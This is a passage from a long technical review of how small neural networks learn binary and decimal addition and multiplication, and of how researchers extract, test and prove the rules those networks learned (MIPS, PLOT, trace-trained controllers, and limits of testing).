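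The trained networks also contain a good deal of design. Zarechnev started from someone else's 242-parameter network, inspected the trained weights at each stage, and built the patterns into the next version. For example, training had placed the digits on an ellipse within half a percent of a circle, so Zarechnev made it a circle. The final network learned all 57 parameters from a random start, but it received position codes that already matched up digits in the same column of the two numbers, so it did not have to learn that pairing.

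Runs of a single architecture give better evidence of a gap between what a network can represent and what training finds. About nine in ten seeds failed with the 75-parameter network, although the successful seed showed that correct weights existed. The 1986 adder had the same problem when it got stuck on 3 + 3. Changing MicroAdder's training data and schedule seems to have removed much of the difficulty, so what training finds depends on the examples as well as the architecture.

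Making a network smaller did not always make it harder to train. Sharing one set of scaling weights among three parts of the network failed in a 170-parameter version, which got 61.5% right, but worked in versions with 74 or fewer parameters. Zarechnev concluded that each constraint had to be retested at every size.

### What a score of 99% leaves untested

An adder that cannot carry properly could still pass the 99% threshold. Suppose an adder checks only a fixed number of lower columns, as Quirke and Barez's does, and misses any carry that started further away. The table shows how such adders would perform on random 10-digit sums, where a column starts a carry 45% of the time and can pass one on 10% of the time.

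| Columns it looks down | Accuracy | Expected errors in 10,000 sums |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 3,500 |
| 2 | 96.4% | 360 |
| 3 | 99.7% | 31 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 3 |
| 5 | 99.998% | 0.2 |

An adder that looks three columns down sees enough to qualify. One that looks five columns down would have about an 80% chance of a perfect score on the random sums, but it would fail on 9,999,999,999 + 1.

AdderBoard's checking program also runs ten special cases, including the longest carry chains. These cases would expose such an adder, but the contest's stated threshold applies to the random sums. In Paradigm's contest, the ten cases count towards the same 99% threshold, so an entry can fail all ten and still qualify.

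Most of the leading entries get all 10,010 sums right, which is much stronger evidence than a score of 99%, but the test covers only a tiny part of the 10²⁰ possible pairs. The program's random seed is also public, so anyone can generate the test set in advance. Ganesan's adder passed with three different seeds, so its success is unlikely to have depended on one particular set.

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) used binary addition to measure how well rare errors can escape detection in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*. They trained transformers to judge whether a proposed sum was correct, giving them the correct carries and intermediate sums during training. At each of three operand lengths, 150 transformers passed two checks without an error. Each check used up to 20,000 pairs of numbers and tested each pair with its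 correct sum and with every version of that sum that had one bit flipped.

On a larger test set, 1 of the 150 transformers made errors at 8 bits, 10 at 10 bits and 44 at 12 bits. The errors were very rare. At 10 bits, the faulty transformers made a median of 5 errors each on about 3.1 million test questions. These ten transformers had no errors in common. Ten well-chosen questions would have exposed them all, but a random sample would have needed about 3.0 million questions for a 95% chance of doing so.

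Choosing the questions more cleverly does not always solve the problem. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis proved that an idealised type of transformer, given one more attention head and six more numbers per position, can compute any of a huge family of near-copies of any function the original could compute. Each near-copy is wrong only for inputs that contain one particular pattern of bits, so ruling them all out takes at least one example for every pattern, and the number of patterns grows exponentially with the length of the input. The theorem covers every set of weights such a transformer could have, including many that training may never produce. The trained transformers are therefore important evidence, because their rare and mostly separate errors arose without anyone deliberately introducing them.

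## A recurrent network's adder turned into Python code

Tests could not rule out rare errors in transformers that add. A short program is easier to trust because people can read it line by line and prove it correct. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) built MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), a system that tries to turn a trained network into such a program without anyone inspecting the weights. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's internal parts produce its outputs, and program synthesis is the automatic writing of programs.

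Other researchers had already extracted finite-state machines from recurrent networks. In the journal version of their paper, Michaud and colleagues say they wanted to add to this work by splitting the hidden state into separate variables and finding a short formula for each.

### Four groups of hidden states

The networks in this study have two parts:

new hidden state = f(old hidden state, input)

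output = g(new hidden state)

Both f and g are small ReLU networks, each ending in a linear layer. For addition, the network receives one pair of bits at a time, starting with the lowest, and outputs one bit of the answer.

MIPS first looks for the smallest network that can do the task. It ranks about 75 million combinations of sizes and trains with five seeds at each size it tries. It moves to larger sizes until one seed gets every answer right in a test batch of 65,536 examples, and then works back down. The network that goes on to the next stage is therefore unusually small and the best of several attempts.

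For binary addition, the search chose a hidden state of two numbers and four ReLU units in f. (The paper's table lists the four units under g, but it seems to have swapped the headings, since the search puts a one-layer g ahead of everything else.) Three ReLU units would be enough. If t is the total of the two bits and the incoming carry, then

next carry = ReLU(t − 1) − ReLU(t − 2)

sum bit = ReLU(t) − 2 × next carry

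Either all five seeds failed at that size or the search skipped it.

The adding machine described at the start needs only two states, "carry" and "no carry", because its output depends on the input as well as the state. The recurrent network's output depends only on its new hidden state, so that state must record both the answer bit and the carry. That makes four combinations, one for each possible column total from 0 to 3. When Michaud and colleagues plotted 10,000 hidden states from the trained network, the points formed four tight groups at the corners of a parallelogram.

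MIPS then records which group follows which:

| Current group (answer bit, carry) | After 00 | After 01 or 10 | After 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

The network has only four unlabeled clumps of points, so MIPS has to work out the labels in this table. There are 24 ways to assign the four pairs of bits to the clumps. MIPS tries them all and keeps the one that leads to the shortest program. This works only for very small states, since three bits allow 40,320 assignments and four bits allow about 21 trillion.

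### The program and its proof

A table of bits always has a formula: list every combination that gives 1 and join them with OR. If the order of the inputs doesn't matter, MIPS also looks for a formula based on how many of them are 1, and it keeps whichever is shorter. For each of the ten columns, the finished Python program does the following, with s and t as the two input bits:

answer bit = carry XOR s XOR t

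next carry = 1 if carry + s + t > 1, otherwise 0

This is the ripple-carry adder. The old answer bit no longer appears because it doesn't affect what comes next, as the matching rows in the table show.

Any exact solution had to record the carry somewhere, because the two numbers arrived aligned with the lowest bits first, and the network had to output each bit before seeing the next column. The result is therefore less of a discovery than it may seem. MIPS does show that training found a clean version of this obvious solution, with distinct states that encode only the carry.

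The program also describes some parts of the network better than others. MIPS got the four groups and the moves between them from the network itself, but it selected the formulas because they were short. The XORs are therefore not evidence that the network computes XORs, and the network's four ReLU units may well compute something closer to the sums of ReLUs above.

For a simpler task, the AND of two bits, the generated program is correct but describes both the task and the network poorly. The network is entirely linear, so it can't compute AND exactly. Its recorded loss of 0.0303 matches what the best linear formula, (s + t)/2 − 1/4, would give. That formula gives −0.25, 0.25 or 0.75, which round to the right answers. The program instead keeps two bits of state and checks for six different combinations of four bits.

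Michaud and colleagues proved the addition program correct in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. They translated the program by hand and added statements that must hold on every pass through the loop. One states that the carry from the previous column is 1 if at least one of that column's operand bits was 1, unless the operand bits differed and the answer bit was 1. Transformers can find the carry from their own last digit in much the same way. Dafny confirmed that the program always agrees with Dafny's built-in addition.

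The Dafny code fixes the length at ten bits and drops the final carry, so the proof covers only 1,048,576 pairs, although according to the paper it shows that the program adds any binary numbers. A computer could try all of these pairs. The proof by induction for the two-state adder extends the result to every length, provided the program loops over more than ten columns. Later proofs by Papazov and colleagues, which include multiplication, cover every length directly.

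Like those proofs, Dafny's proof applies to the program, not directly to the network. The network's test loss was zero to the precision printed, so its hidden states can't have strayed far over ten columns. Neither the proof nor the tests establish how the network behaves on longer runs.

### Why the weights look random

Before this processing, the weights of even the smallest networks looked random. Michaud and colleagues explain this by the many ways to store the same information. Suppose f and g are both linear:

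new h = W × h + V × x + b

output = U × h + c

Here h is the hidden state, x is the input, and W, V and U are tables of weights. Now choose any matrix A that has an inverse, and let the network store A × h instead of h. The output stays the same if the weights change as follows:

| Old weights | New weights |
|---|---|
| W | A × W × A⁻¹ |
| V | A × V |
| b | A × b |
| U | U × A⁻¹ |

The last change undoes the disguise, because U × A⁻¹ × A × h is just U × h.

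Take the task of adding the last two numbers in a list. A tidy network would store the current number, p, and the previous one, q. At each step the old p becomes q, the input becomes p, and the output is p + q. Another network could store these two quantities instead:

a = p + q

b = 99 − p

The new a should be the input plus the old p, which is x + 99 − b. The new b is 99 − x, and the output is simply a. For the inputs 3, 5 and 4, the two networks behave like this:

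| Input | Tidy state (p, q) | Disguised state (a, b) | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3, 0 | 3, 96 | 3 |
| 5 | 5, 3 | 8, 94 | 8 |
| 4 | 4, 5 | 9, 95 | 9 |

The disguised version is the program MIPS generated for this task. The matrix A has rows (1, 1) and (−1, 0), and the 99 is a constant that the biases can absorb. Before MIPS processes a network, the matrix is unlikely to be this simple. Its entries could be numbers like 0.83 or −1.4, and then none of the stored values would be whole numbers.

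For a hidden state of n numbers, A has n² entries to choose. That makes four for this network and 6,561 for the largest in the study, which had 81 hidden numbers. All versions have the same loss, so the random starting weights largely determine which one a run ends up with.

The binary adder has the same freedom even though its f is nonlinear, because the layers on either side of the hidden state can absorb A and its inverse. Many recurrent networks have less freedom because they apply an activation function directly to each hidden number, so mixing the numbers beforehand usually changes the result. Reordering the units still makes no difference, so a unit's position has no meaning in these networks either.

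### Two programs for adding five numbers

MIPS uses this freedom to choose an A that makes the weights as simple as possible. It first rescales the hidden states, then looks for the Jordan normal form, in which the hidden numbers affect one another as little as possible. Further steps simplify the input weights, move constants out of the hidden state, and round any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.

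Michaud and colleagues show the effect with two programs that add the last five numbers, one made without these steps and one with them. In the table, x is the new input, x₀ to x₄ are the last five inputs, newest first, and S is their sum. The third column shows what each variable in the long program stores, which can be worked out from the rules.

| Variable | New value, long program | What it stores | New value, short program |
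|---|---|---|---|
| a | −b + c + 190 | 198 − x₁ − x₂ | x |
| b | b − c − d − e + x + 480 | S + x₁ − 11 | a |
| c | b − e + 8 | S − x₀ − 3 | b |
| d | −b + e − x + 472 | 483 − S | c |
| e | a + b − e − 187 | x₁ + x₄ | d |
| Output | 483 − d | S | a + b + c + d + e |

The short program stores five numbers and adds them up. The long one does the same job with the same amount of memory, but each of its variables mixes numbers together. The variable d already holds 483 minus the answer, while e holds the sum of the second-newest and oldest numbers, which a programmer would have no obvious reason to store.

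The long program contains only whole numbers because another part of MIPS looks for evenly spaced values in the hidden states. In the paper's example, the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are each 0.2 more than a multiple of 1.5, so MIPS can replace them with 1, 2, 4 and 5. When there are several hidden numbers, the points form a grid, and the same grid can be described with many different sets of axes. The long and short programs use different sets. Finding the grid makes a program exact, but how readable it is depends on the choice of axes.

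Choosing the axes also involves some guesswork. A network that stores two numbers has a table W with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. If training leaves 0.01 in place of one particular zero, the mathematically correct simplification has the entries 0.1 and −0.1 and no longer looks like a memory. MIPS therefore treats such deviations as errors, even when they are as large as 0.7. It assumes that the network is an imperfect copy of something exact, which was reasonable for these tasks but wouldn't be for a network whose method really is approximate.

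### Which networks MIPS could read

MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's latest model when Michaud and colleagues ran the comparison in January 2024, solved 30 from examples. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not, including binary addition. GPT-4 Turbo is now long out of date, so the comparison is weak evidence about current language models.

Michaud and colleagues had discarded every task that their networks failed to learn perfectly, so the score of 32 measures only how often MIPS could read a successful network. The rate at which training and extraction together would solve a new problem must be lower. The 62 tasks do not include multiplication.

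MIPS recovered addition in base 2 but not in bases 3 to 7, although the networks had learned all of these tasks perfectly, with two hidden numbers each and only slightly more units than in binary. The difference probably lies in the formulas MIPS can find. In binary, it can always fall back on listing the combinations that give 1. In base 3, the state has six combinations of digit and carry, so MIPS has to search for a whole-number formula, and it only tries formulas of up to six symbols. The natural rule for the answer digit, (s + t + carry) mod 3, has seven symbols (four numbers and three operations).

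The limit can't be the only obstacle. MIPS found the five-symbol rule for a running total modulo 3 but failed on the equally short rules for moduli 4 to 8.

Michaud and colleagues name two general causes of failure: noise, and networks that do not use separate states. In a task involving the difference between two absolute values, the hidden states nearly formed a grid, but noise led MIPS to assign a few of them the wrong whole numbers. A person could still have guessed the formula from the resulting table, but the automatic search required a perfect match. In other tasks, such as telling whether 0 or 1 has appeared more often, a network can keep one continuous value, which MIPS cannot represent. Primozic's bracket counter and, in effect, the 8-bit adder also used continuous values, so MIPS in its current form would be a poor tool for reading either.

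### Finding the carries in a larger state

A different approach is to start with a suspected algorithm and look for its variables inside the network. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) does this for a recurrent network that adds two 4-bit numbers, again with the lowest bits first. The network has a hidden state of 16 numbers and gets all 256 sums right.

The test is patching, which copies internal values from one sum into another. In binary, 5 + 2 produces no carry from the ones column, while 1 + 1 produces a carry of 1. If a ripple-carry adder working on 5 + 2 received the carry from 1 + 1, its answer would change from 7 to 9. So if some part of the network's hidden state holds this carry, copying that part from 1 + 1 into 5 + 2 should also change the network's answer to 9. Copying the whole hidden state should give 8 instead, because it would also copy the lowest answer bit of 1 +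 1, which is 0.

PLOT speeds up the search for the right part of the hidden state. It records how swapping each carry changes the ripple-carry adder's answers and how swapping each part of the hidden state changes the network's answers, then matches the most similar patterns. The table shows how often the best swaps had the predicted effect, averaged over five seeds.

| Method | Agreement |
|---|---|
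| PLOT on individual hidden numbers | 79% |
| PLOT on combinations of hidden numbers | 94% |
| PLOT, then a trained search for the best combination | 99% |
| Trained search alone | 99% |

The 79% is less impressive than it looks, because a swap that did nothing would score 50%. Half the score comes from cases where the carry is the same in both sums. The trained search did equally well without PLOT but took 55 seconds instead of 15.

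In one network, PLOT found the three carries in the hidden states after the first, second and third columns, which is where they had to be. PLOT needed only one or two combinations of hidden numbers for each carry, but 8 or all 16 of the numbers when it used them individually. The carries were therefore spread over many hidden numbers, even though this type of network has gates that act on each number separately and so can't mix them as freely as the MIPS networks could.

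PLOT provides evidence about the network's mechanism because it changes the internal state and checks the consequences. But Chang and colleagues had to supply the ripple-carry adder in advance, and their method would not have produced another algorithm if that one had been wrong. They also note that high agreement on the tested pairs does not prove an exact match.

### Rebuilding code from examples alone

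The Discovery Agent in *Agentic Reverse Engineering* (Dong, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tries to write a program that reproduces eight input-output examples, without examining a network's internals. A language model proposes changes to the code, the system runs each version, and the model receives feedback on where that version failed. The model is instructed to try simple constructions first and to use loops only when nothing simpler works.

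Dong and colleagues modelled their 62 basic tasks on those of MIPS, and the agent solved 38 of them. This doesn't make it a better version of MIPS, because although it had far fewer examples, it used a language model trained on a lot of human code and had no network to explain.

Binary addition was not among the 38. The agent's program fitted all eight visible examples but only 11 of the 15 hidden ones. Eight examples of this kind contain about 50 columns, which would almost certainly show every transition of the two-state adder, so the agent had the information it needed. In bases 3, 4, 6 and 7, the programs also fitted every visible example but got at most three of the 15 hidden ones right. The agent solved a separate task called "Binary Addition" in a group meant to be harder, so something besides the rule itself must affect the outcome.

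Of 42 failed runs that Dong and colleagues analysed, 36 had fitted all the visible examples. Their programs averaged 834 characters, compared with 250 for the successful ones, which suggests that they contained many special cases instead of the general rule.

Even a perfect program from this agent would describe only a network's behaviour. For example, given only the sums that Litzenberger's running-total transformer outputs, the agent could write a correct ripple-carry adder, although that transformer never computes a carry.

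## Learning from worked traces, with a proof of the extracted rule

The agent that rebuilt code from examples often fitted every visible example and then failed on the hidden ones. More examples make this less likely but can't rule it out, because infinitely many rules agree with any finite list of sums. Papazov and colleagues trained their networks on every visible step of a worked calculation rather than only on sums and answers. They then extracted an explicit machine from the trained networks and proved that it is correct for numbers of any length.

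### Plus and quus

In 1982 the philosopher Saul Kripke illustrated the problem with an invented operation called quus. It gives the same answer as plus when both numbers are below 57, and otherwise gives 5. If someone has only added numbers below 57, their past answers fit both operations.

He and Wu (2027), in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, report something similar in trained networks. Their network stores records under the readings of cyclic counters and retrieves a record by returning a counter to the same reading. The controller that moves the counters never receives the readings, so it cannot use them to measure the input's length. He and Wu trained the network on binary sums and their answers, then tested it on inputs of 41 to 500 symbols.

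| Longest training input | Test scores of three networks |
|---|---|
| 5 symbols | 44%, 48%, 49% |
| 10 symbols | 83%, 72%, 77% |
| 20 symbols | 99.1%, 97.5%, 98.6% |
| 40 symbols | 99.8%, 98.9%, 99.5% |

All of these networks fitted their training data but learned something other than the correct rule. By He and Wu's measurements, inputs of up to nine symbols contain every situation that can arise in a correct procedure for this task, so training on ten symbols covered them all.

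He and Wu prove that spare memory makes this possible. Attaching a counter that stops at m + 1 to a correct controller with k states produces a controller with (m + 2) × k states. This larger controller can follow the correct procedure on every input of up to m symbols and give wrong answers on all longer ones, so tests on inputs of up to m symbols cannot detect the fault.

He and Wu call the rule learned from ten symbols a quus, but the comparison is inexact. Quus departs from addition at a definite number, while these networks made more errors at higher bits. They did not extract the rule, so it may just be an approximation to addition that gets worse as the numbers get longer.

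### What input–output examples can identify

Gold proved in 1967 that no algorithm can learn every computable function, even from an unlimited supply of examples. In his setting, the learner receives input–output pairs one after another and guesses a program after each. It succeeds if its guesses eventually settle on a correct program, even if it cannot tell when that has happened.

The proof builds a function that a given learner fails to learn. The function outputs 0 until the learner's current program predicts another 0 for the next input. This must happen eventually, or the learner would fail on a function that stays at 0 from then on. The function then outputs 1 for that input, and the process repeats. The resulting function is computable, but the learner's program predicts it wrongly infinitely often. According to Papazov and colleagues, Gold also showed that letting the learner choose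 the inputs doesn't help.

Gold's theorem rules out only a single learning method that works for everything. Addition itself can be learned, since a learner that always guesses addition gets it right. The theorem therefore did not imply that training the Neural GPU on answers alone would fail.

A learner could go through a list of all programs and keep the first one that fits the examples so far, but some programs never stop, and no general method can tell these from slow ones. A trace removes this obstacle because it shows each action in a calculation that took a known number of steps. The learner can run a candidate for that many steps and reject it at the first wrong action. Papazov and Flammarion proved in 2025 that such a search eventually identifies any controller of the kind described next. But the time and memory it needs grow exponentially with the controller's size, which is why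 Papazov and colleagues turned to gradient descent.

### A controller that works on a grid

Their controllers read and write one cell of an unlimited grid at a time, then either stop or move one cell left, right, up or down. The grid can hold numbers of any length, so the controller needs only a small, fixed memory.

The researchers wrote an "expert" controller by hand for each task. The binary addition expert has 11 states, including a stopping state. The two numbers start in one row with a plus sign between them. The expert erases the digits of the right-hand number one at a time, starting with the lowest, and adds each to the left-hand number, which becomes the answer. A marker in the row below shows which column comes next.

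Adding 1 + 1 this way takes 26 steps. The table shows the six steps in which the expert picks up the right-hand 1 and adds it.

| Step | Reads | Writes | Moves | What the hidden state records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | blank | down | there is a 1 to add |
| 10 | blank | blank | left | there is a 1 to add |
| 11 | blank | blank | left | there is a 1 to add |
| 12 | + | + | up | there is a 1 to add |
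| 13 | 1 | 0 | left | there is a carry |
| 14 | blank | 1 | down | the digit is finished |

The training traces contain everything in this table except the last column. In 1 + 0, steps 10 to 12 look exactly the same, although the digit to add is now 0. The learner therefore has to work out that the symbol erased in step 9 matters in step 13, and find a way to store it in between. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* compares the learner to a student who watches a teacher's chalk move across a blackboard but can't see the teacher's thoughts.

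### The network and its training

The main network is a differentiable finite-state transducer, a version of a finite-state machine that gradient descent can train. Its hidden state h is a list of numbers, and three tables of weights determine each step:

new h = A[x] × h

scores for the symbol to write = B[x] × h

scores for the move = C[x] × h

Here x is the symbol in the current cell, and A, B and C each have a separate table for every possible symbol. All three lines use the old h. The network writes the highest-scoring symbol and makes the highest-scoring move. It has no activation function.

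This can imitate a machine with 11 states if h has 11 numbers, with a 1 in the current state's position and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying by A[x] can then move the 1 to the next state's position, while B[x] and C[x] give the right actions a score of 1. Training need not produce this tidy version, since the hidden numbers can be mixtures, as in the networks that MIPS untangled.

During training, the network receives the symbols the expert read. At each step, the loss compares the network's scores with targets of 1 for the expert's action and 0 for every other action. The starting weights are fixed, with every A[x] leaving h unchanged and B and C all zeros, so in these networks the seed affects only the data.

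### Numbers a thousand times longer

The table gives the results for each task, including the two decimal ones. The researchers tried nine training schedules per task, which differed in the number of updates and in how the update size changed.

| Task | Training traces | Longest training numbers | Longest numbers tested | Schedules that passed at that length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 25 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits | 5 of 9 |
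| Binary multiplication | 100 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits | 3 of 9 |
| Decimal addition | 250 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits | 5 of 9 |
| Decimal multiplication | 10,000 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits | 2 of 9 |

The 25 addition traces cover about an eighth of the 196 possible pairs of binary strings with up to three digits, including strings with leading zeros. The successful network has 891 parameters.

To pass, a network had to match all of the expert's actions on ten random pairs and on all pairs of repdigits (numbers that repeat a single digit). All nine schedules for binary addition passed the random tests at 5,000 digits, but four failed on repdigits. The Neural GPU had also done well on random numbers and badly on structured ones.

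Repdigits, which are a weak test for most binary adders, are a much better one here because the expert adds the second number one digit at a time. The first addition is all ones plus one, so the carry travels through all 5,000 places. The whole calculation takes 50,070,010 steps, compared with 70 for the same sum with three digits, and a single wrong action would count as failure.

The network did not need exactly 11 hidden numbers to agree fully with the expert in training. With 8, 14 or 17, it still passed the binary addition test at 5,000 digits, but with 5 it did not.

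Papazov and colleagues also trained two standard recurrent networks, a plain one and a GRU, which adds gates, on 25 traces for binary addition and 100 for binary multiplication. Both passed at the same lengths as the new design. These were selected runs with different settings, so they show that other architectures can learn the tasks, but not how reliably they do so.

Progress during training was uneven. After 500,000 updates, the GRU for addition passed random tests at 5,000 digits but managed only 526 digits on repdigits, so someone who stopped training when the random tests looked perfect could have ended up with a faulty adder. The GRU passed both tests only after 900,000 updates. One addition run of the new design dropped from 2,630 digits on repdigits to 1,062 before it reached 5,000.

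### Why no test length is enough

In the earlier paper from 2025, binary addition worked for numbers of up to 3,850 digits and binary multiplication for up to 600, where the tests ran out of computer memory. These tests do not guarantee correct results for longer numbers, because no general method can calculate how long the tested numbers must be for the tests to be conclusive.

The 2026 paper proves this with the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops, which Alan Turing showed no algorithm can answer in every case. For any program, one can build two controllers that each simulate it for n steps when given an input of n symbols, taking the same visible actions as they do so. If the program has stopped by then, the controllers finish with different actions. Otherwise they finish with the same one.

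These controllers agree on every input only if the program never stops. If we could calculate a safe test length, we could run both controllers on all inputs up to that length and learn whether the program ever stops. No algorithm can determine this for every program, so none can calculate the safe length.

This is consistent with He and Wu's proof that a sufficient training length always exists for their type of learner if its controller has a limited number of states. There are only finitely many such controllers, and each faulty one fails at some length, so the longest of these lengths is enough. The same reasoning works for controllers on a grid. A sufficient length exists for any given number of states, but there is no general way to find it.

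A proof may still be possible for a particular controller, but a network's weights are a poor starting point. The binary adder's 11 hidden numbers, stored with 32 bits each, can in principle take about 10¹⁰⁶ combinations of values. Papazov and colleagues therefore extracted a much smaller machine.

### Turning hidden states into a machine

They ran the trained adder on 100 sums of numbers up to ten digits long and recorded its hidden state at every step. They then linked any two hidden states that were closer than a chosen distance. Each group of linked states became one state of the new machine, and they took the transitions from the recorded steps.

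The program checked that the groups behaved consistently. If the same group and symbol sometimes led to different actions, the chosen distance was too large, so the program halved it and started again. If they led to the same action but to different groups, the program merged those groups and repeated the check. Finally, it combined any states that behaved identically.

For binary addition, this gave a machine with 22 states, twice as many as the expert has. Some of the difference comes from gaps in the records, because the procedure doesn't combine two states if only one has a recorded transition for a symbol. The machine stopped changing after the fourth of the 100 sums. The multiplication machine stopped changing after 42 of 100 and had 61 states, compared with the expert's 32.

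The researchers also tried a variant of the network whose weights are probabilities. After normal training, they added a growing penalty that pushed each set of probabilities towards a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. They then read off the machine by taking the most likely next state and action in each case. The resulting machines had 17 states for addition and 52 for multiplication. The variant never learned the decimal tasks, even on very small training sets.

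### The proof for addition

The proof has two parts. The first shows that the expert adds correctly. Let A be the left-hand number, and let b₀, b₁, b₂ and so on be the bits of the right-hand number, starting with the lowest. After the expert has used k of these bits, its running total is

A + b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂ + … + 2ᵏ⁻¹bₖ₋₁

The formula holds at the start, when k is 0 and the total is A. In each round, the expert adds the next bit in the column above the marker and passes any carry to the left. That raises the total by 2ᵏbₖ, so the formula also holds for k + 1. Once the expert has used every bit, the total is the sum of the two numbers.

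The second part proves that the extracted machine always acts as the expert does. The proof divides the calculation into 27 phases, such as "scan towards the plus sign" or "pass on a carry", and lists the machine's states in each. For the 22-state machine, 50 checks show that for every symbol that can occur in each phase, the machine takes the same action as the expert and moves to a state in the next phase. The two start in matching states, so by induction they never diverge, however long the numbers are.

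Papazov and colleagues give eight such proofs, which cover addition and multiplication in binary and decimal, as well as a controller that can run any program for a simple kind of computer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote the proofs, the researchers verified them, and a program checks the finite lists of transitions.

### Back to the network

These proofs extend to the networks only if a network's hidden state never strays far enough to change an action. For the machines found by grouping, the paper assumes that no further calculation, however long, would change the groups or transitions. The addition machine stayed the same for the last 96 of 100 sums, which supports this assumption but does not prove it.

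The assumption for the probability version is easier to state in numbers. Let μ be the smallest lead that the correct action ever has over another when the hidden state is exact. Let ε be the largest total error in the hidden state, and ρ the largest rounding error in any score. The network always chooses the same action as the machine if

ε + 2ρ < μ

An error in the hidden state can reduce the correct score's lead over the other by at most ε, and rounding can lower the correct score by ρ and raise the other by ρ.

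The penalty pushed the largest probability in each set above 0.9999998 for both binary tasks, so μ is almost 1. The difficulty is showing that ε stays small over any number of steps. If one ten-millionth of the hidden state leaked into the wrong place at every step and stayed there, almost none of the hidden state would still be correct after the 50 million steps of the longest addition test. Later steps may return the leaked part to the correct state, since different states often lead to the same next state, but nobody has proved that they always do.

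### False rules that fit every training trace

The false controllers that Papazov and colleagues built are versions of the quus problem for traces. The false adder is the expert with a counter added to its first step, the scan across the left-hand number. If the scan reaches a fourth digit, the adder stops and leaves the written sum unchanged. On 1111 + 1, it takes the same first three actions as the expert and then halts. The false multiplier stops at the sixth digit in the same way.

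The networks had enough room to learn these rules but did not. The probability version of the adder had up to 33 hidden numbers, and 15 are enough to represent the false adder. Yet in the larger networks, five of six settings passed the full-length tests for each binary task.

Papazov and colleagues conclude that gradient descent has a useful bias towards rules that keep working, but they leave its source open. A preference for the fewest states would not fully explain it, because the false adder has 14 states and the correct ones extracted from the networks have 17 and 22. Some of those states, however, may differ only in situations that never arise in a real sum.

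The starting weights might help. Since every A[x] initially leaves the hidden state unchanged, reading a fourth digit has the same effect as reading a third, and nothing in the training data favors changing that. But they can't be the whole explanation either, because the plain recurrent network for addition started from random weights and also succeeded.

The evidence for the bias is also limited to two false rules that the researchers chose. A network is unlikely to learn to count to three and then stop when nothing in the data favors it. Networks may be more prone to other mistakes. The four addition runs that failed only on repdigits evidently made some, but the paper does not identify what those runs learned.

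### How much the traces give away

The traces show the full schoolbook method, including the order of the steps, where to place the marker, which way a carry moves and when to stop. A trace of 1 + 1 supplies 26 correct actions, whereas the answer alone supplies two bits. Because the traces already contained a method for adding, the network only had to learn what an 11-state controller must remember to produce those actions.

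That is still a difficult inference problem. Efficient non-neural methods can learn a finite-state machine from well-chosen strings of symbols, but here the learner sees only the strings that come up in actual calculations. Papazov and Flammarion proved that under this restriction, no method can learn every controller from traces whose number and length grow only polynomially with the controller's size. A method that succeeds on arithmetic may therefore fail on other tasks.

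As Papazov and colleagues recount, Cai, Shin and Song trained a network in 2017 on traces that also showed which subroutine was running and when it finished. The network added 5,000-digit decimal numbers, and the team proved it correct for all inputs. The newer work needs less supervision because it does without the subroutines, and it also handles multiplication.

Hou and colleagues (2025) went further and trained transformers on traces that included the machine's internal states. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* objects that this comes close to "trivializing the task". Even so, when multiplying decimal numbers by a number of at most three digits, the transformers only generalized from 50-digit to 100-digit numbers, with 97% accuracy. Detailed traces are evidently not enough by themselves. A small controller that keeps track of its state and can move freely over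 its working space probably also matters, but the two studies differ in too many ways to separate the causes.

Papazov and colleagues did not train the same controllers on answers alone, or on traces with some of the steps removed. That comparison would be the best test of the traces' value. Without it, we don't know how much of the expert's work the traces must include for a network to learn the rest.

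### A guarantee about training

The eight proofs cover particular machines whose training had already succeeded. They don't show that another run would succeed, and many runs failed. In a 2025 NeurIPS paper, by contrast, Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis proved that training itself leads to exact binary addition and multiplication with high probability.

Their proof is for an idealised network with infinitely wide layers. In that limit, the effect of training follows a fixed formula, called the neural tangent kernel, so one can calculate the outcome without training the network. Their training data consist of templates for individual instructions, which the network applies one after another to carry out a calculation. This also gives the network the method, since someone has to break addition or multiplication down into those instructions first.

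According to Papazov and colleagues, the guarantee holds for a fixed amount of memory, so longer numbers that need more memory require new training. The theory also requires combining many trained networks. Back de Luca and colleagues tested it on a simpler task, rearranging bits, because training enough networks for arithmetic would have taken too much computation.

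## Why the weights do not show the procedure, and what this means for prediction

The table compares ten networks that learned to add or multiply. They worked in binary unless the first column says otherwise.

| Network | Input layout | What the designer supplied | Procedure found | Strongest evidence of correctness | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 adder, 2 bits | All four bits at once | Direct connections from inputs to outputs | Thresholds on the sum, plus a unit for the lowest bit | All 16 sums | 3 + 3 = 4 in many runs with two hidden units |
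| Neural GPU | One number after the other | A local rule, repeated once per symbol | Unknown | Random 2,000-bit numbers | Long carries, in networks of the same design |
| Wei's multiplier | Square grid | All products of two bits, and an odd/even signal | A local rule that nobody has extracted | Tests at up to 4,096 bits | None reported |
| NCPU adder, 8 bits | Two columns of discs | The layout and a local rule's form | Carry passed from bit to bit | All 65,536 pairs | Six or seven wrong sums; answers decay in long runs |
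| Primozic's adder, 8 bits | All 16 bits at once | A wave-shaped activation function | Analog sum, turned back into bits by waves | 32,385 pairs | None reported |
| Transformer for addition modulo 113 | One symbol per number | Weight decay | Rotation around circles | Nearly all unseen pairs, plus interventions | Most unseen pairs, until late in training |
| GPT-J (decimal) | One symbol per number | Nothing specific to addition | Circles of several periods, perhaps with other methods | All 10,000 sums of numbers below 100 | About a fifth of those sums |
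| MicroAdder (decimal) | Digits with position codes | Codes that match up columns | Midpoints on an arc, with a carry | Contest test that includes the longest carries | Operands above ten digits untested |
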